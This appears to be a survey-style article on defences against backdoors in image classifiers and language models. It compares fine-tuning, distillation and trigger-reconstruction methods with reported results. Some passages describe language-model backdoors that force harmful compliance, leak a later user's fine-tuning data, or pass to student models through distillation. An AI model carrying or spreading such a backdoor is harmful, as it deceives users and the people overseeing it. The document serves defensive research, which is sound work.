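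Over 19 combinations of attack and poisoning ratio on CIFAR-10, FST lowered the average attack success rate from 87.8% to 0.5% in ten epochs, while clean accuracy fell by one point. It still worked with 50 clean images. Clean accuracy fell further, from 85.2% to 79.7%, for a pretrained transformer on Tiny ImageNet. Resetting the classifier and fine-tuning the whole network without FST's penalty did almost as well there, with an attack success rate of 1.9% compared with 0.2% for FST.

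Unlike the family as a whole, FST relies on a particular part of the network, the classifier. In VGG19-BN, whose classifier has more than one layer, FST failed when Min and colleagues applied it only to the last layer but worked when they applied it to the whole classifier. Dunnett and colleagues point out that the penalty doesn't account for the classifier's size, so a value of α that suits one architecture may not suit another. Min and colleagues used an α of 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for Tiny ImageNet.

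### Looking for weights that tolerate disturbance

FT-SAM leaves the classifier in place and changes what counts as a good solution. It looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small disturbance:

minimise over w: max over ε of loss(w + ε), with √(Σ (εᵢ / wᵢ)²) ≤ ρ

Here w stands for all the network's weights, ε for the disturbance and ρ for its maximum size. Dividing each εᵢ by its weight makes the limit relative, so larger weights can change more. Zhu and colleagues chose a relative limit because channels with larger weights tended to react more strongly to the trigger. They set ρ to 2 for CIFAR-10. A disturbance of that size, spread evenly over 11 million weights, would change each one by about 0.06%.

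For each batch of clean images, the method takes four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. Use it to estimate the disturbance within the limit that raises the loss most.
3. Compute the gradient again at the disturbed weights.
4. Go back to the undisturbed weights and update them with this second gradient.

The two-weight network shows why this can help. In the flat valley, where every clean image responds to v at a strength of 0.1, the ordinary loss is zero both at the backdoored solution and at the one with v = 0. With ρ = 0.1, the worst disturbance raises the loss to 0.0178 at the backdoored solution but only to 0.0100 at v = 0, so the objective is now lower for the network without a backdoor. This depends on clean images responding to v at least a little once the weights are disturbed. If they never did, v would have no effect on the disturbed loss either,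 and minimising that loss with FT-SAM would not reduce v.

With only 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, FT-SAM kept the success rates of all ten attacks below 5%. On Tiny ImageNet, with 5% of the training data, the average attack success rate was 1.2% after FT-SAM and 41.8% after plain fine-tuning. But FT-SAM lowered clean accuracy from 56.4% to 52.2%, while plain fine-tuning lowered it by less than one point.

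Dunnett and colleagues note that the limit applies only to the disturbance at each step, so the network can still drift far from its starting weights. The disturbance also comes from the mitigation set, so overfitting is a risk when there are few images. In their tests, FT-SAM removed backdoors less reliably at lower poisoning ratios. Min and colleagues, who concentrated on low ratios, measured an average attack success rate of 22% on CIFAR-10 with a simplified version of FT-SAM, which they used because the original code was not yet public.

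### Sharp and flat minima

FT-SAM fits a more general explanation, in which backdoored networks settle in sharp minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that backdoored models converge to sharper minima than benign ones, and proposes moving them to smoother ones. This is compatible with the picture of a flat valley because a network's weights can move in millions of directions, and the loss can rise steeply in some and stay level in others.

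*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) changes the update rule instead of the objective:

new weights = old weights − learning rate · F⁻¹ · gradient

The Fisher information matrix F measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when its weights change. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of F lengthens the steps in directions where the predictions barely change, such as along the gently sloping valley floor. Because F has a row and a column for every weight being trained, the method trains only one layer to keep the calculation manageable. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it reached a smooth minimum.

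So far, the link between smoothness and backdoor removal is only empirical. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* acknowledges that its method is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. In Min and colleagues' tests, attack success rates after natural gradient fine-tuning averaged 15% on CIFAR-10 and 45% on Tiny ImageNet.

### Why later tests rate plain fine-tuning more highly

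When Dunnett and colleagues compared sixteen methods, only FT-SAM and SAU improved on plain fine-tuning overall. This can be partly reconciled with the earlier failures, because a baseline can be hard to beat when the other methods are unreliable too. In these tests, Blended and SSBA remained the hardest attacks for most methods. Still, the published results for plain fine-tuning disagree even for the same attack. At a poisoning ratio of 10%, Min and colleagues found that it removed Blended, while Zhu and colleagues found that it left an attack success rate of 82%.

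The learning rate probably explains part of this. Zhu and colleagues used 0.01, while Min and colleagues tried values up to 0.03 on networks they had trained differently. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) varied the rate. Backdoors survived 100 epochs at 0.0001, faded gradually at 0.001, and disappeared within one epoch at 0.1, though this last rate also reduced accuracy somewhat. Sha and colleagues therefore propose raising and lowering the rate repeatedly, so that the high values erase the backdoor and the low ones preserve accuracy. This method, with peaks of 0.1, cut the success rate of the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.8% to 8.1%.

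The claim in the paper's title is less convincing for a defender with little data, because these experiments used the entire clean training set. With 20% of that set, the Blended attack's success rate still fell to 4.4%, but with 10% (5,000 images, twice the standard mitigation set) it stayed at 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 made the method effective again with 10% of the data, but reduced the Blended model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%.

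More clean data doesn't consistently help fine-tuning remove a backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues increased the clean data from 5% to 10%, the attack success rate after plain fine-tuning fell from 66% to 10% for the input-aware attack and from 94% to 69% for LF, but rose from 36% to nearly 100% for Trojan.

Fine-tuning is also more likely to remove a backdoor when the network has something to learn from the new data. In Li and colleagues' experiments on evolving models, each update used images with slightly different colours from the last. Without updates, accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have fallen from 92% to 74% over 15 rounds, so every round produced errors to correct. BadNets, Blended and WaNet backdoors all faded as the updates continued. Sha and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning removed most backdoors when it adapted a network to a new task. A defender who fine-tunes on familiar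 images gets much less of this effect.

The original training schedule can also affect whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. Xu and colleagues report that fine-tuning removed BadNets in all 11 runs of one set-up but in only one of eight runs in another. They also report that removal was less reliable if the learning rate had never been lowered during the network's original training.

### When accuracy recovers but the backdoor stays

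A defender can't tell from clean accuracy whether fine-tuning has removed a backdoor. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) tested fine-tuning of the final layers on about 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. In a small convolutional network, clean accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one epoch, close to the clean model's 80.2%, but the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time even after 20 epochs. In a ResNet-18, the attack success rate fell from 93.5% to 40.3%. With the same architecture on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it fell to 3.1%.

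There is less evidence from language models, but it is similar. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) tested backdoors in BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences. Two older kinds of backdoor worked at a learning rate of 0.00002, began to weaken at 0.00005 and succeeded less than half the time at 0.00007. Normal learning rates for fine-tuning BERT run from 0.00002 to 0.00005, so routine fine-tuning would often have left these backdoors working. A third kind survived until the rate was too high for the model to learn its task properly.

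*BadReasoner* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 100 clean examples did not remove a backdoor that makes a model's reasoning needlessly long. The test used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the result may not apply to full fine-tuning. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) studies a backdoor that makes a model reveal the data a later user fine-tunes it on. The revealed text matched that data more closely as fine-tuning went from one epoch to ten. The paper attributes the backdoor's survival to the trigger instruction being so different from the instructions in the user's data that training on them hardly affects the model's response to the trigger.

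## How can distillation clean a model without a clean teacher?

In distillation, a student network learns to copy a teacher. Developers mostly use it to compress large models, but defenders can also use it to try to filter out a backdoor. If the defender uses only clean images for the copying, the teacher's backdoor stays inactive and the student trains only on the teacher's normal behaviour. This approach assumes that the backdoor doesn't pass to the student when the images contain no trigger, but it doesn't depend on where the backdoor sits in the network.

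A defender who has only a backdoored network must make both teacher and student from it. Two identical copies would produce the same outputs for every image, so the distillation loss would be zero and training would change nothing. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) avoids this by fine-tuning the teacher first. Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled data (BCU) leaves the teacher as it is and replaces some of the student's weights with random values.

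### Copying where the network responds

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, used 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data (2,500 labelled images) and a WideResNet, an image network whose layers form three groups. NAD works as follows:

1. Copy the backdoored network and fine-tune the copy on the clean images. This is the teacher, and its weights then stay fixed.
2. Take the original backdoored network as the student.
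3. Run a batch of clean images through both networks and compute an attention map after each group of layers.
4. Adjust the student so that it classifies the images correctly and its maps become more like the teacher's.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a few epochs, and stop when validation accuracy no longer improves.

An attention map shows where in the image a group of layers responds most strongly, regardless of which channels respond. (It has nothing to do with the attention mechanism in language models.) In the version that worked best, the map adds up the squared activations of all channels at each position:

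map(position) = Σ over channels of (activation at that position)²

The table works this out for one clean image and an invented layer with two channels and four positions.

| Position | Student's channels | Student's map | Teacher's channels | Teacher's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 and 0 | 4 | 2 and 0 | 4 |
| Top right | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
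| Bottom right | 1 and 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

NAD then divides each map by its length, so that only the pattern counts and not the overall strength. The student's map has length √(16 + 4 + 4 + 25) = 7 and becomes (0.57, 0.29, 0.29, 0.71). The teacher's has length 5 and becomes (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The distance between them is about 0.59. The full loss adds up these distances over the three groups of layers:

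loss = classification loss + β · Σ over groups of ‖ student's map / its length − teacher's map / its length ‖

### How clean images could reach the backdoor

In the example, the student's second channel responds to the bottom right corner, where a BadNets patch would be, even though the image is clean. Fine-tuning has removed that response from the teacher. To match the teacher's map, the student has to weaken its own response to the corner, which may also weaken the channel's response to the real trigger.

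Li and colleagues argue that the map can affect backdoor channels even when clean images do not activate them, because it combines all channels, but the formula doesn't quite support this. A small change in an activation a changes a² by about 2a times as much. At the bottom right, the loss therefore pushes the second channel, whose activation is 2, twice as hard as the first, whose activation is 1. If the second channel's activation were 0, the loss would not push it at all through the map. The loss can therefore affect a backdoor channel only if the channel responds at least faintly to clean images or depends on earlier weights that active channels also use.

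BadNets succeeded 98.4% of the time when Li and colleagues aligned the raw activations channel by channel, compared with 3.8% when they aligned the maps. They suggest that the trigger's effect is spread over many channels, so no single channel differs much between teacher and student, while the map adds these small differences together.

The comparison of different kinds of map is harder to interpret. Without squaring, the BadNets attack succeeded 6.9% of the time when the map was a sum over channels and 12.3% when it was a mean. But a mean is the sum divided by the number of channels, and dividing each map by its length cancels that factor. The two losses should therefore be identical, and the gap of about five points is probably chance variation between runs.

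### A half-cleaned teacher

NAD needs a teacher whose attention maps are less affected by the backdoor than the student's, so it depends on how thoroughly fine-tuning has already removed the backdoor from the teacher. When Li and colleagues swapped the roles, using the backdoored network as the teacher and the fine-tuned one as the student, the attack weakened only slightly.

The teacher can still carry part of the backdoor. After fine-tuning alone, the Trojan attack still succeeded 72% of the time and a clean-label attack 75%, but NAD reduced these rates to 20% and 9%. Li and colleagues suggest that the effect accumulates because the student copies the teacher's response to the trigger, which fine-tuning has already weakened, while also learning directly from the labels.

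The student can also copy what remains of the teacher's backdoor. In longer runs of 20 epochs, it eventually overfitted to the partly cleaned teacher, so NAD stops training early. Repeating the procedure up to five times did not improve the results further and sometimes raised the attack success rate by about two percentage points.

A teacher trained from scratch on the 2,500 clean images has no backdoor to pass on, but five such teachers, with different architectures, reached only 61% to 65% accuracy. Distilling from them cut the success rate of BadNets to between 3% and 5%, but the student's accuracy fell from 85.7% to between 74.5% and 79.1%. With a fine-tuned teacher, the student's accuracy fell to 81.2%.

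*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which introduces BCU, shows what happens when fine-tuning fails. The researchers used 2,500 clean images to repair ResNet-18 networks trained on German traffic signs, with 14 backdoored networks per attack. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Attack | Before repair | Fine-tuning | NAD | BCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
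| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Blended | 100% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Input-aware | 98.7% | 58.9% | 46.9% | 0.2% |
| Clean-label | 94.7% | 67.7% | 37.8% | 0.9% |
| SIG | 97.8% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 1.6% |
| WaNet | 93.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Fine-tuning alone barely weakened either the SIG or the BadNets backdoor. NAD, which uses the fine-tuned network as its teacher, removed most of the BadNets backdoor but failed completely on SIG. A high attack success rate in the teacher therefore doesn't always mean that NAD will fail. Fine-tuning may improve the teacher's attention maps before it changes the teacher's predictions on triggered images.

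In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) extend NAD by also aligning the relations between a network's attention maps. They report attack success rates up to 95% lower than with NAD.

### Copying the output probabilities

BCU doesn't need fine-tuning, because the backdoored network is itself the teacher. The procedure has four steps:

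1. Copy the backdoored network to make the student.
2. Replace a random share of the student's weights with new random values.
3. Run unlabelled clean images through both networks and convert their class scores into probabilities.
4. Adjust the student's weights so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for 100 epochs.

To get the probabilities, BCU divides each class score z by a constant T, the *temperature*:

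p(class k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ over classes j of exp(z_j / T)

A higher temperature T spreads the probability more evenly across the classes, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks the less likely ones. With scores of 4, 2 and 0, for example, the top class has a probability of 87% at T = 1 and 67% at T = 2.

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which BNP also uses, but here it compares the two networks' probabilities:

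loss = average over images of Σ over classes k of p_teacher(k) · log( p_teacher(k) / p_student(k) )

If the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss for that image is about 0.18.

The random replacement damages both the normal skill and the backdoor. Distillation on clean images then trains the student to recover the normal skill but not the backdoor. In ResNet-18, Pang and colleagues reset 1% of the weights in the earliest layers and 27% in the last two blocks, about a fifth of the network overall. Most of the reset weights are in those last two blocks, because they are by far the largest.

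Pang and colleagues reset larger shares of later layers because their plots of the network's features suggested that resetting early layers destroys its normal skill, while resetting later ones mainly breaks up the backdoor. In their tests, the exact pattern mattered less than they imply. Resetting the same share of every layer gave an average attack success rate of 3.9% and a clean accuracy of 91.4%, compared with 3.7% and 91.6% for the increasing shares. Only the reverse pattern, which resets mostly early layers, was clearly worse. It lowered attack success to 2.1%, but clean accuracy fell to 86.3%.

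Removing a capability from a language model, rather than a backdoor, can involve a similar trade-off. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that first suppresses the capability, then adds noise to the weights of a copy of the suppressed model and trains the copy on that model's outputs. Adding more noise made the capability harder to restore by retraining, but distillation took more compute.

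### Labels and sources of images

The two methods make quite different demands on the defender.

| | NAD | BCU |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Fine-tuned copy of the backdoored network | The backdoored network itself |
| Student | The backdoored network | A copy of it, partly reset |
| What the student copies | Attention maps inside the network | Output probabilities |
| Labels | Needed for both teacher and student | Not needed |
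| Images | Same kind as the training data | Same kind works best, but others are possible |
| Weights reset | None | About a fifth in ResNet-18 |

The drawback of training without labels is that the student also copies the teacher's mistakes. On traffic signs, fine-tuning and NAD both raised average clean accuracy from 97.9% to 99.8%, while BCU lowered it to 97.1%.

BCU can use images that belong to none of the model's classes. The teacher still assigns class probabilities to such an image, and these carry some information about how it distinguishes its own classes. Pang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 networks that began with an average clean accuracy of 92.7%.

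| Source of unlabelled images | Number | Average attack success rate | Highest rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 3.7% | 9.9% (WaNet) | 91.6% |
| Traffic signs | 2,500 | 18.0% | 83.9% (WaNet) | 82.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2,500 | 15.3% | 61.8% (Blended) | 91.1% |
| ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes | 20,000 | 9.7% | 22.6% (WaNet) | 92.0% |

Variety seems to help, since with 2,000 photographs in total, attack success tended to fall as the number of classes rose. Adding more images did not always help. The success rates of Blended, SIG and WaNet rose as Pang and colleagues added more photographs from the two ImageNet collections. They suspect that some of these photographs contain light noise similar to the triggers. The trigger in this version of Blended is itself a random noise pattern. If they are right, the images must be free of anything that happens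 to activate the backdoor, as well as of deliberately added triggers.

### Does the backdoor stay behind?

Several studies have more directly tested the presumption that the backdoor won't transfer, by distilling a backdoored teacher into a student that has no backdoor. NAD and BCU have a harder task because their students start with the backdoor, or with what remains of it after a partial reset. Distillation must then remove the student's existing backdoor as well as avoid transferring the teacher's.

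The results for image classifiers are mostly reassuring. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *INK*, distilled networks carrying four existing kinds of backdoor, including WaNet, on trusted data. Attack success rates were 79% to 99% in the teachers and at most 3.5% in the students. This held when the student had a different architecture, when the trusted images came from a different dataset, and when the student learned a slightly different task.

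In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with language models. They took six versions of Llama 2 with backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests, and used each as the teacher for a clean Llama 2 model. The students learned to match the teacher's probabilities on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The backdoors worked between 10% and 93% of the time in the teachers and at most 5.7% of the time in the students. Trigger words were rare or absent in Alpaca, so the data contained almost no information about them. This is a weaker test than the one on images because four of the six teachers had success rates below 25%, but the success rate of the strongest backdoor still fell from 93% to 2%.

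These results do not extend to every backdoor. De Muri and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also found triggers that pass to students, with success rates of up to about 60% in language models and above 85% in image classifiers. The defender also has to trust the data used for distillation. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025) found that poisoned images can plant a backdoor in the student even when the teacher is clean.

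What the student copies also affects whether it inherits the backdoor. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained one Qwen and one Gemma teacher to refuse any request containing a trigger. The students learned either from text the teacher wrote or from its probabilities for each next word, using either 3,000 ordinary questions or 3,000 sequences of numbers. The table shows how often models refused triggered requests, averaged over four triggers and four students.

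| Model | Refusals of triggered requests |
|---|---|
| Backdoored teachers | 99.6% |
| Students before distillation | 2.2% |
| Students, from the teacher's written number sequences | 2.1% |
| Students, from the teacher's written answers | 1.3% |
| Students, from the teacher's probabilities on number sequences | 9.9% |
| Students, from the teacher's probabilities on questions | 31.0% |

A written answer shows only the word the teacher chose at each step. The probabilities also show how likely it was to choose other words, and this apparently includes traces of the backdoor. When the models learned from probabilities on questions, the individual results behind the average varied widely across triggers and students, from 6.5% to 85.5%. Mansurov and colleagues ran most settings only once, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the difference between the two kinds of copying appears in nearly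 all of them.

Mansurov and colleagues had another language model judge whether each answer was a refusal. The usual measure counts an attack as successful only if the model repeats the exact refusal sentence from the poisoned training data. Every student would have scored 0% by that measure, because the students refused in their own words.

BCU also copies the teacher's probabilities, but there is little sign that these carry much of the backdoor in image classifiers. Pang and colleagues tried copying only the teacher's most likely class instead. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 3.7% to 2.8%, almost entirely because of a drop for the WaNet attack, and accuracy fell by about one point. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success rose slightly.

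More worrying for BCU, a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher can learn the backdoor from unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student, from the same original model, on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 sequences of numbers, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The rate was 20.2% for female names the teacher had not seen in training.

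This contradicts the general form of the presumption, because the student picked up a conditional behaviour although neither the trigger nor the triggered behaviour appeared in the copying data. Earlier work on this effect, called *subliminal learning*, found that a preference for owls passed between models with the same origin but not between models with different origins. BCU's student shares about four-fifths of its starting weights with its teacher, so the effect could in principle occur there too. The low attack success rates on CIFAR-10 suggest that the effect is weak in that setting, but the experiments on language models used far more copying data.

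Mansurov and colleagues' finding that written text transfers almost nothing may also depend on the amount of data. Dubiński and colleagues list a second successful transfer of the French backdoor, this time from written number sequences, but it used 4.5 million sequences and a different kind of teacher.

### Small clean teachers for language models

Few defences apply distillation to language models that already contain a backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports that removal methods for these models typically require the trigger, a clean reference model or a lot of computing. The best-known distillation method, W2SDefense, requires a clean reference model, so it doesn't solve the problem that NAD and BCU address.

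The reference model can be much smaller than the model under repair, however. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, use BERT or GPT-2 as the teacher and a poisoned model such as Llama 3 as the student. They assume that the defender can download a clean copy of the small model from its official source and has clean, labelled examples of the task. The method has three steps:

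1. Add a layer to the small model so that its final features have as many dimensions as the large model's.
2. Fine-tune all of the small model's weights on the clean examples. This is the teacher.
3. Train the large model on the same examples with LoRA, so that only the added weights change.

The loss in the third step has three parts:

loss = α · classification loss + β · divergence between the two models' output probabilities + γ · squared distance between their final features

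Zhao and colleagues tested this on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. After ordinary LoRA training on clean reviews, a backdoor triggered by a rare character string still worked 93% to 99.8% of the time in three large models. W2SDefense reduced this to between 2% and 7%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged. It was less reliable on news articles with four categories, where a backdoor triggered by a particular sentence structure still worked 16% to 47% of the time, compared with 78% to 95% after LoRA training alone.

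They also removed parts of the loss to see which mattered. The table gives success rates for a backdoor triggered by a fixed sentence, again on film reviews.

| Parts of the loss | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 99.9% | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| Classification and output probabilities | 84.3% | 91.2% | 68.5% |
| Classification and features | 5.4% | 5.8% | 32.6% |
| All three | 9.1% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

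Copying the teacher's probabilities did little by itself, even though the teacher was clean. The poisoned model already classifies most clean reviews correctly, so its probabilities don't have to change much to match the teacher's. Its features can still be very different, and aligning them forces larger changes inside the model. The same reasoning would explain why NAD aligns internal signals, since its student also starts with the backdoor intact. It would also explain why BCU can rely on output probabilities, since it has already reset part of the student.

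## Can the defender rebuild the trigger and train it away?

When a defender fine-tunes or distills a model on clean data, the training loss doesn't measure how the model responds to the trigger. Synthesis-unlearning tries to add that response to the loss. The defender first searches for a surrogate trigger, then either adds it to clean images and trains the model to label them correctly, or prunes the units that respond to it most strongly.

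The approach assumes very little about where the backdoor sits. If a surrogate trigger makes the model misclassify an image, the gradient of that error reaches whichever weights contributed to it. The approach assumes much more about the trigger's form, because the search can only find the kinds of change it was designed to represent.

### The smallest patch for each class

Neural Cleanse computes the smallest patch that sends every image to a given class, repeats this for each class, and checks whether one of the patches is unusually small. If the backdoor's trigger is a small patch that sends every image to the target class, the smallest patch for that class can't be larger than the trigger. Sending every image to any other class should take a much larger patch.

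Wang and colleagues describe a patch with two sets of numbers. The pattern Δ gives a colour for each pixel. The opacity m, between 0 and 1, determines how far that colour replaces the original:

changed pixel = (1 − m) · original pixel + m · Δ

For each candidate class t, the search solves

minimise over m and Δ: loss(changed images, t) + λ · (sum of the opacities)

The first term is low when the network assigns the changed images to class t. The second keeps the patch small, because each pixel the patch covers increases the sum by at most 1. During the search, the method adjusts λ so that the network assigns more than 99% of the clean images to class t once the patch is added.

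To decide whether a patch is suspiciously small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the patch sizes from their own median:

anomaly index = |patch size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant 1.4826 puts the index on the scale of standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

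Suppose the patches for ten classes have sizes 12, 57, 58, 59, 60, 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64. The median is 60. The sorted distances from the median are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 48, so their median, the MAD, is 2. The smallest patch has an index of 48 / (1.4826 × 2), or about 16, far above the threshold. The patch of size 57 has an index of about 1.

Real networks gave smaller gaps. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the index was above 3 for all six backdoored networks and below 2 for all the clean ones. The test found the true target class every time, but it also flagged 23 classes without a backdoor in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes. Wang and colleagues consider such false alarms harmless, because a small patch can easily make the network choose those classes and the repair can cover them too. The test needs most classes to be free of backdoors, because if more than half had small patches,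 the median would be small too.

### One search for every class

The defender doesn't know the target class, so they must run a separate search for each class. In the face recogniser with 1,283 classes, each search took 14.6 seconds on average, and all of them took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. For larger networks with 2,622 classes, Wang and colleagues estimated that the full analysis would take up to 17 days. Because of these running times, Dunnett and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse only on CIFAR-10.

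The search can be shortened considerably because each patch's approximate size is clear after a few steps, and the rest of the search only refines the patch. Wang and colleagues therefore stopped all 1,283 searches early, then finished them only for the 100 classes with the smallest patches and for another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal range of sizes. The shortened search took 1.3 hours and still found the target class, with nine false alarms.

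The search also assumes that one patch works on images from every other class. An attacker could restrict the trigger to images of a single class. To cover that case by brute force, a defender would have to search every pair of source and target classes, which takes 90 searches instead of ten for ten classes and about 1.6 million for 1,283 classes.

### How close does the rebuilt trigger come?

The rebuilt patches worked at least as well as the real triggers, sending more than 97.5% of images to the target class, but they weren't always the same patches. The table compares the two by size, measured as total opacity, and by how strongly they activate the units in the second-to-last layer that are most relevant to the backdoor.

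| Network and trigger | Size of real trigger | Size of rebuilt trigger | Activation, relative to the real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, white square | 16 | 12 | 89% |
| Traffic signs, white square | 16 | 15 | 89% |
| YouTube faces, white square | 25 | 23 | 86% |
| PubFig faces, white square | 576 | 171 | 74% |
| Trojan attack, square | 3,481 | 311 | 47% |
| Trojan attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574 | 50% |

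In the first four networks, which carry BadNets backdoors, the rebuilt patch appeared in the same place as the real one and looked roughly similar. In the two Trojan networks, it appeared elsewhere, looked different and was about a tenth of the real patch's size or slightly more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan attack creates a broad weakness that many patterns can exploit, and the search finds the smallest of them.

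The rebuilt patch's small size helps with detection, because the patch stands out even when the real trigger is large. It is less clearly helpful for removal, because a model that learns to ignore the small patch may still respond to the larger trigger, which drives the same units about twice as hard.

### When the trigger covers the whole image

Neural Cleanse can represent a blended image, but it is harder to find. On a 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, a picture overlaid at 20% opacity has m = 0.2 at all 1,024 pixels, so its mask totals about 205. In the ten-class example, a patch with a total of only about 60 is enough for an ordinary class. If a patch of that size also works for the infected class, the search will return it instead of the real trigger. The infected class then looks like any other, so the test misses the backdoor. The method can still succeed if a small part of the overlaid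 picture is enough to activate the backdoor, as with the Trojan networks.

No single pattern and opacity can reproduce WaNet's warping or the input-aware trigger. Triggers can also be natural features, such as a particular style of glasses for a face recogniser. Abbasi and colleagues point out that removing patches often fails against these "semantic" triggers because they resemble ordinary variation in the data.

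### Rebuilding a trigger that varies

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks via Trigger Reconstruction and Model Hardening*, presented at the WACV computer vision conference in 2026, introduces MARTINI, a method meant to cover both patches and semantic triggers. It searches for a transformation rather than a pattern. An encoder converts the image into internal features, a small trainable layer alters them, and a decoder turns the result into an image. The search adjusts the trainable layer until the new images affect the model as the backdoor does, while penalties keep them close to the originals. MARTINI then retrains the model on these images with their correct labels.

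A transformation can produce different changes in different images. Suppose each new pixel equals 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times its right-hand neighbour. A pixel of brightness 100 with a neighbour of 50 darkens to 90, while a pixel of 50 with a neighbour of 100 brightens to 60. Neural Cleanse's formula would instead move both pixels towards the same colour.

Across 14 attacks on image classifiers, MARTINI reduced the average attack success rate from 96.56% to 5.17%, while the best of 12 other methods reduced it to 26.56%. These results depend heavily on the choice of attacks. FT-SAM, one of the 12, left an average success rate of 2.5% in its own paper's tests on ten attacks. MARTINI's tests included several attacks that change an image's style or texture, which the older tests mostly lacked.

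The penalties are essential. On one CIFAR-10 network, the full method left an attack success rate of 1.4%, but dropping any one of four penalties raised it to between 32% and 43%. Without them, the search probably finds images that the model misclassifies for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. MARTINI also works to some extent on text. In three sentiment classifiers whose trigger was a phrase, it reduced attack success from above 90% to between 14% and 18%.

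Another way to handle varied triggers is to search the network's internal signals instead of the pixels. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) computes a change to these signals for each class, identifies the poisoned class by the unusually small ℓ2 norm of its change, and uses that change in fine-tuning. This applies Neural Cleanse's test to internal signals. It should work best if the trigger shifts the signals of all images in much the same way. The measurements behind FIRE suggest that how consistent the shift is depends on the attack and the layer.

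### Training with the right label or against the wrong one

MESA and BAERASER rebuild the trigger in the same way but differ in how they train it away. Both train a generator, made of several smaller models, to produce a range of plausible triggers instead of a single best one. Both also require the target class and the trigger's rough position and size, which someone who has only downloaded a model would rarely know. Neural Cleanse could in principle estimate all three, but the combined method would then work only where Neural Cleanse does.

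For the repair, MESA trains the model to give the correct label with and without the generated trigger:

loss = λ · loss(clean images, correct labels) + (1 − λ) · loss(triggered images, correct labels)

BAERASER instead trains the model away from the target class:

loss = λ₁ · [loss(clean images, correct labels) − loss(triggered images, target class)] + λ₂ · (weighted size of the changes to the model's weights)

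The minus sign causes trouble because the subtracted loss has no upper limit. If p is the probability that the model gives to the target class on a triggered image, this loss is −log p, which is 4.6 when p is 1%, 9.2 when p is 0.01%, and 18.4 when p is one in a hundred million. The backdoor stops working long before p reaches 0.01%, but training can still lower the objective by making p smaller. Going from 0.01% to one in a hundred million raises the subtracted loss by 9.2. A ten-class model that has forgotten its normal task and gives every class the same probability has a clean loss of 2.3, so the objective can improve even while the model becomes useless.

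BAERASER's last term counteracts this by penalising changes to the weights, but Dunnett and colleagues warn that the unbounded part of the loss can still dominate after a few steps. The additive method NPD avoids the problem by using −log(1 − p), which can't fall below zero, so once p is small, reducing it further barely lowers the loss.

### When the trigger moves to another class

Training against the target class, a form of unlearning known as gradient ascent, has a second weakness. *Don't Shift the Trigger* reports that this method moves the trigger's effect to other classes instead of eliminating it.

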